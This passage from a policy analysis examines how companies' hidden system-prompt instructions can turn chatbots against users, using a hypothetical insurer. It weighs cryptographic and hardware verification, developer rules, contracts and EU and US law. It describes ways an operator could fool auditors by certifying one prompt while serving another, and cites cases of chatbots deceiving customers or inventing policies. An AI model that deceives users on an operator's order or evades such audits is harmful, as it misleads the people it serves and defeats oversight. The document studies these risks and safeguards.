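*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of this general kind for existing LLM APIs. Each record ties a request to its reply. If another company rewrites the request on the way, the record shows whether the customer had agreed to accept the change. This could help Calder discover that its chat supplier had added a line. It would help a member less, because any text that Calder adds to her message could count as an accepted change. *AEX* offers a protocol design without evidence from a large public service.

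A signature proves who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true. For example, Calder could sign the hash of a legitimate prompt while sending the model a different one.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including software with administrator rights. The hardware can sign a hash of the software and data inside, a process called attestation. If the software that assembles Calder's requests ran there, an auditor could check that it used the approved prompt. The auditor would first have to inspect that software, because attestation identifies code without showing what it does.

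*Trust, but verify* (2025) points out a further gap. Even if a particular model is running in the protected area, the server may answer users' requests with another one. The same applies to prompts. Calder could keep the approved assistant running for certification and send members to a different one. This would be much harder if each member's encrypted connection ended inside the protected area, because the member's messages would go directly to the certified software.

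Protected hardware can also slow a model down. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that trusted execution environments have little computing power for language models compared with graphics processors (GPUs). It proposes running the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU and using the trusted environment as the basis for verifying them. The hardware that Cai and colleagues tested barely slowed their model, so the slowdown depends on the equipment. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which applies signing and logs to systems in which models call tools, warns that designs based on protected hardware may be hard to deploy across different systems.

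Some schemes check a model's weights but not its prompt. *AttestLLM* (2025) verifies models that run on users' own devices by checking a random selection of layers at intervals. Suppose someone has altered one of 40 layers and each round checks four. One round misses the change 90% of the time, but 20 rounds all miss it 12% of the time. Calder's product manager could edit the prompt without failing any of these checks, because the edit doesn't change the layers.

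A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a given model produced a reply, without revealing the model or requiring special hardware. According to *Trust, but verify*, one proof for a small model with 13 billion parameters took 13 minutes on expensive GPUs. At that speed, proving one reply in each of Calder's 10,000 daily conversations would take about 90 such systems running continuously, though newer methods may be faster.

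Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs would both certify a prompt that discourages appeals just as they would an honest one, so someone who doesn't answer to Calder's managers would still have to read the certified text and judge it.

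## Limiting what operators may instruct through model rules, contracts and law

Anyone who judges a certified prompt needs a standard for what an operator may put in it. Model developers set such standards through training and contracts, and governments set them by law.

### Customisation and abuse

Calder has ordinary reasons to name its assistant, limit it to insurance and have it recommend Calder's plans, and members expect this from an insurer's website. But the same kinds of instruction can work against members. One commercial prompt collected by Lin and colleagues included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant", which uses a persona to hide from users that they are talking to an AI. Another banned emotional topics and instructed the model to offer no guidance or support if users persisted, which could leave someone in danger without help.

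A practical test is whether an instruction would still work if the user could read it. A member who reads "recommend Calder's plans" won't be surprised and can allow for the bias, but "don't mention appeal deadlines" stops working once she reads it. The test suits instructions meant to influence a user's decision, not those Calder has honest reasons to hide, such as its fraud checks. An instruction that passes can still harm a member, for example if it has the assistant openly pressure her to decide at once when she is anxious.

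Four cases show where the test gives a clear answer and where it doesn't:

- *Silence about a competitor.* A member asks whether another insurer is cheaper, and the assistant says it can only discuss Calder's plans. She knows where she stands and can look elsewhere. If it told her that no other insurer covers her treatment, without knowing that, it would cross the line.
- *An undisclosed commission.* The hospital network pays Calder $40 for each member who has a scan at Northfield. The assistant recommends Northfield at $600 over an equally good clinic at $450. A member who pays 20% of the price loses $30, and she would probably have discounted the advice had she known about the payment.
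- *Denial of a refund that is owed.* Calder charged a member twice, and the assistant tells her that she isn't entitled to the money. No disclosure could make this instruction acceptable.
- *A political slant.* An instruction to argue against public health insurance is unremarkable in a campaign group's chatbot that carries the group's name. In Calder's assistant, members would take the same argument for neutral information.

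### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the limits, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The new edition groups the rules under five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

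In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found that the order of authority and the "red-line principles", a set of basic commitments by OpenAI, were fundamentally unchanged. The examples in the October 27, 2025 edition are therefore still a reasonable guide to how OpenAI treats operators, although the company may have revised individual ones.

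In one of those examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores, and to steer customers who ask about them back to its own products without disparaging the rivals. OpenAI says the assistant should follow these instructions, which answers the first case.

The other three are harder because OpenAI makes honesty only a default. The model should not lie or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, but OpenAI said in March 2026 that explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity. Operators rank above users, so on this reading the default protects a member only until Calder explicitly instructs the model otherwise.

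Calder would then be subject to OpenAI's hard rules, which no operator can override. They cover violations of law, among other things, and OpenAI also commits in a red-line principle not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Falsely telling a customer that no refund is due when the law requires one should fall under these rules. It is less certain that they cover an undisclosed commission, especially if everything the assistant says about the clinic is true.

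OpenAI allows operators to give their applications a political slant. In its example, the operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT, a stricter rule forbids the model to let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

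The October 2026 edition adds a rule that the model may not slant an answer to suit what it guesses the user wants to hear. For example, a user who once said he was a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a court decision, because he hasn't asked for slanted news. The model may, however, slant an answer on an operator's explicit order.

OpenAI is stricter about its own sales. A root rule forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other model providers. In the rule's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model answers that the free plan may be enough. Her situation is much like that of the airline customer choosing between a voucher and a refund, but the rule doesn't protect the airline customer because an airline isn't a model provider. A separate rule forbids the model to steer the user towards "an agenda of its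 own", but that doesn't cover the voucher either, because the agenda is the airline's.

### Anthropic's constitution and other developers' rules

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives users more protections that an operator can't remove. Operators may limit the subjects Claude discusses, give it another name and personality, and have it decline to reveal certain facts, but they may not turn it against the users it serves. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their interests, or help the operator break consumer protection or privacy law at users' expense.

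Under these rules Calder could forbid the assistant to discuss appeals, but a member who asked about them would at least learn that she had to ask someone else. This protection doesn't help a member who doesn't know she can appeal. Whether Claude should volunteer the appeal deadline depends on how it weighs the operator's restriction against its duty not to create a false impression.

The table applies both documents to the four cases. Where neither developer gives a matching example, the entry is an interpretation.

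| Case | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about a competitor | Allowed | Allowed, if users learn what the assistant can't help with |
| Undisclosed commission | Against the honesty default, which an explicit order may override | Unclear if the assistant only stays silent, barred if it poses as neutral |
| Denial of a refund that is owed | Barred if it breaks the law or amounts to targeted manipulation | Barred |
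| Political slant | Allowed in operators' applications, restricted in ChatGPT | Balanced by default, though operators may change this within limits |

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's text as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character. Rules are easier for an auditor to check. A model with good judgement could recognise a harmful order even if nobody had foreseen its wording, but Calder would find it harder to predict what the model will refuse.

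For Google, Meta and xAI, the nearest public equivalents appear to be usage policies, which set out what customers may do but don't specify in comparable detail what a model must still do for users when an operator's instructions conflict with their interests. Even a detailed document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI repeated in October that its current models don't fully reflect its document, and tests have found that models differ widely in how readily they promote an operator's goal.

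### Usage policies and platform review

A usage policy binds the operator by contract, so it can apply even when the model follows a bad instruction. OpenAI warns, next to the affirmative-action example, that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and may lead to action against the account. Anthropic's usage policy treats insurance decisions as a high-risk use and requires review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI is involved. Calder's assistant might fall under that rule if members relied on its answers as decisions about their cover.

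The developer's contract is with the operator, Calder, and not with Calder's product manager. If the manager adds a harmful line to the system prompt on his own, the developer can only act against Calder, even though Calder is also his victim. The risk of losing its account gives Calder a reason to control its staff. That threat is weaker against a large operator, because the developer would lose a major customer's revenue by closing the account.

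Developers have suspended operators over problems that outsiders could see in the product. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, a company that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. In November 2025, it suspended the toy maker FoloToy after a consumer group reported that the company's talking bear had discussed sexual subjects and told testers where to find knives. There appears to be no public case in which a developer suspended an operator for giving a chatbot a hidden sales goal.

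App-store review can miss changes to a phone app's system prompt, because the prompt usually sits on the operator's server and the operator can change it after approval without submitting a new version. A store that also hosts the chatbot can read the prompt at any time, but it would have to keep checking to catch such changes.

Under another proposal, operators would register their commercial goals with the platform that hosts their chatbots. Calder might register the goals of recommending its own plans and of recommending Northfield in return for a commission. The platform could compare the register with the system prompt and show users the entries that affect them.

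Registration would help to trace a push to an operator that hides its goal, which Jiang and colleagues found hard to do from replies alone. Repeated pushes towards an unregistered product wouldn't prove a breach, but they would justify inspecting the prompt.

An operator could defeat the register by describing its goal vaguely. "Help members choose suitable care" could describe both an honest assistant and one that favours Northfield. The register would also miss a goal that Calder pursued through retrieval settings, unless the platform checked those too. No major platform appears to require such a register yet.

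### The EU AI Act

Governments have written standards for AI systems, but Lin and colleagues found none with concrete guidance on what a system prompt should or shouldn't contain. The law mostly regulates what the chatbot does to people. Even the Shanghai court in the AlienChat case applied a general law on obscene material.

The closest rule to a ban on hidden goals is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

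An assistant that uses a customer's poverty to sell her a voucher comes close to the second practice, but losing $270 on a ticket may not meet the threshold of significant harm. Talking a patient out of finishing a course of antibiotics more plausibly would. According to the Act's preamble, the ban should also not cover common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising.

The maximum fine under Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. Regulators appear not to have published any Article 5 fine over a chatbot's hidden commercial goal, so nobody yet knows how they would measure the harm when thousands of customers each lose a small amount.

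Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This would rule out the instruction never to admit to being an AI. It doesn't require the operator to disclose its system prompt, commercial goals or the documents it has left out of the corpus. Calder's assistant could comply by introducing itself as an AI and still not mention appeals.

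### Consumer and data protection law

Consumer law has no comparable threshold of significant harm, so it covers ordinary sales manipulation better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false statements and the omission of material information when they are likely to change the average consumer's decision. It also covers a trader who knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That rule could apply to an assistant that pressures a distressed customer, whatever model it uses. The directive also bans search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot's recommendation of Northfield counts as a search result.

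In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but state regulators supervise most of the insurance business and would be more likely to investigate Calder. Federal rules require employer health plans that refuse a claim to explain in writing how to appeal and to allow at least 180 days for the appeal. If Calder sent that notice, it could argue that the assistant's silence did not hide the deadline. The member might still miss it because she asked the assistant what to do next instead of rereading the letter.

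A company can also be liable without intending to deceive anyone. Lin and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that invented a refund policy. It belonged to Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal ordered in February 2024 to pay the customer about C$650 in damages because it "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate". The same reasoning could help a customer who is wrongly refused a refund by a chatbot, whether a manager ordered the lie or an employee slipped it into a help article. It helps less when the chatbot leaves information out, because the customer has no false sentence to quote.

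Data protection law limits the use of chatbots to draw out personal information and the misuse of chat logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell people why it collects their data, and health data need a specific legal ground such as explicit consent. A prompt that told the assistant to ask about a member's partner when the member had asked about an MRI would be hard to justify. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data.

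The GDPR also lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If an operator's software added details about a customer to the system prompt, such as her age or diagnosis, she could request them. She would have no such right to prompt text that applied to every customer, because it contains no data about her. In the United States, Calder would instead have to follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which for many purposes limits an insurer to the minimum health information it needs.

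### US federal procurement

Neumann and colleagues write that some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes. A US executive order of July 23, 2025 is looser. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A vendor may show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, or it may offer specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

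The White House budget office issued guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement procedures. New contracts must make compliance a condition of payment or continued use, and a vendor that fails to comply can lose the contract.

The condition about what users can readily see is close to the test of whether an instruction would survive disclosure. But the rule covers only ideology in models that federal agencies buy, so a different rule would be needed to stop a government chatbot from favouring a contractor's paid service without saying so. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to be excluded, so the government that checks for political slant has itself taken a side on what counts as slant. There appears to be no public case of an agency ending a contract under this rule.

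### Whether model rules give developers too much power

Model rules work because the developer can make a model disobey its operator. The developer, which is also an insider, can use the same ability to favour its own interests. It trains the weights, can add messages that Calder never sees, and decides which of Calder's instructions count as abuse. Neumann and colleagues point out that the value judgements of a model's creators become constraints that look objective.

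OpenAI writes that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore keeps the fixed rules few. This leaves users less protected, because operators can switch off any protection that OpenAI leaves as a default. A longer list of fixed rules would protect members from Calder, but it would also give OpenAI more control over both.

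The developer can also change the rules on its own. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. The latest revision moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as unwanted purchases or deleted files, from root level to user level. Mowshowitz reports an assessment he got from an AI model that this made no practical difference, but on paper operators can now override a rule that they previously couldn't.

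One reply is that the developer has this power whether or not it publishes rules. Without a public text, OpenAI could have weakened the side-effects rule without outsiders knowing. OpenAI has also used the text to limit itself. In September 2025, it placed its root rules above its own system messages, which had previously had the same authority. It has also promised not to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity. These commitments constrain the staff who write system messages, though OpenAI can repeal them.

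A better reply is to keep the fixed rules narrow. "Don't tell a customer that she isn't owed money when she is" leaves the developer far less room for its own opinions than "Be fair about public health insurance", because the facts of her case decide the answer. On this view, developers should set fixed rules against lying to users about their rights, hiding that they are talking to an AI, and exploiting their distress, and leave political slant to disclosure and law. The undisclosed commission could be handled by a fixed rule or left to disclosure and law. A duty to disclose payments is narrow enough to be a fixed rule, but the model can follow it only if someone tells it about the payment.

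Public input is a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed it in response to some disagreements. OpenAI still decided which changes to adopt.

Operators can also leave a developer whose rules they dislike. That limits the developer's power over Calder, but it doesn't necessarily help members. If Calder's managers want the line about appeals to work, they can switch to a model with weaker rules or run an open-weight model they have trained themselves. Only the law applies to Calder whichever model it chooses, and it can also apply to the developer.

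None of these replies shows outsiders whether the developer trained the model on the rules it published. The LessWrong page for *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that a public specification is "cold comfort" if an internal one requires the model to serve the company. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, but they published them on OpenAI's own blog, and tests built from the public rules check only for the behaviour those rules mention. An independent auditor could run more varied tests on the model that customers use, but would probably also need access to the training data and the weights to rule out a hidden loyalty to the developer. Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution gives outsiders a right to that access.
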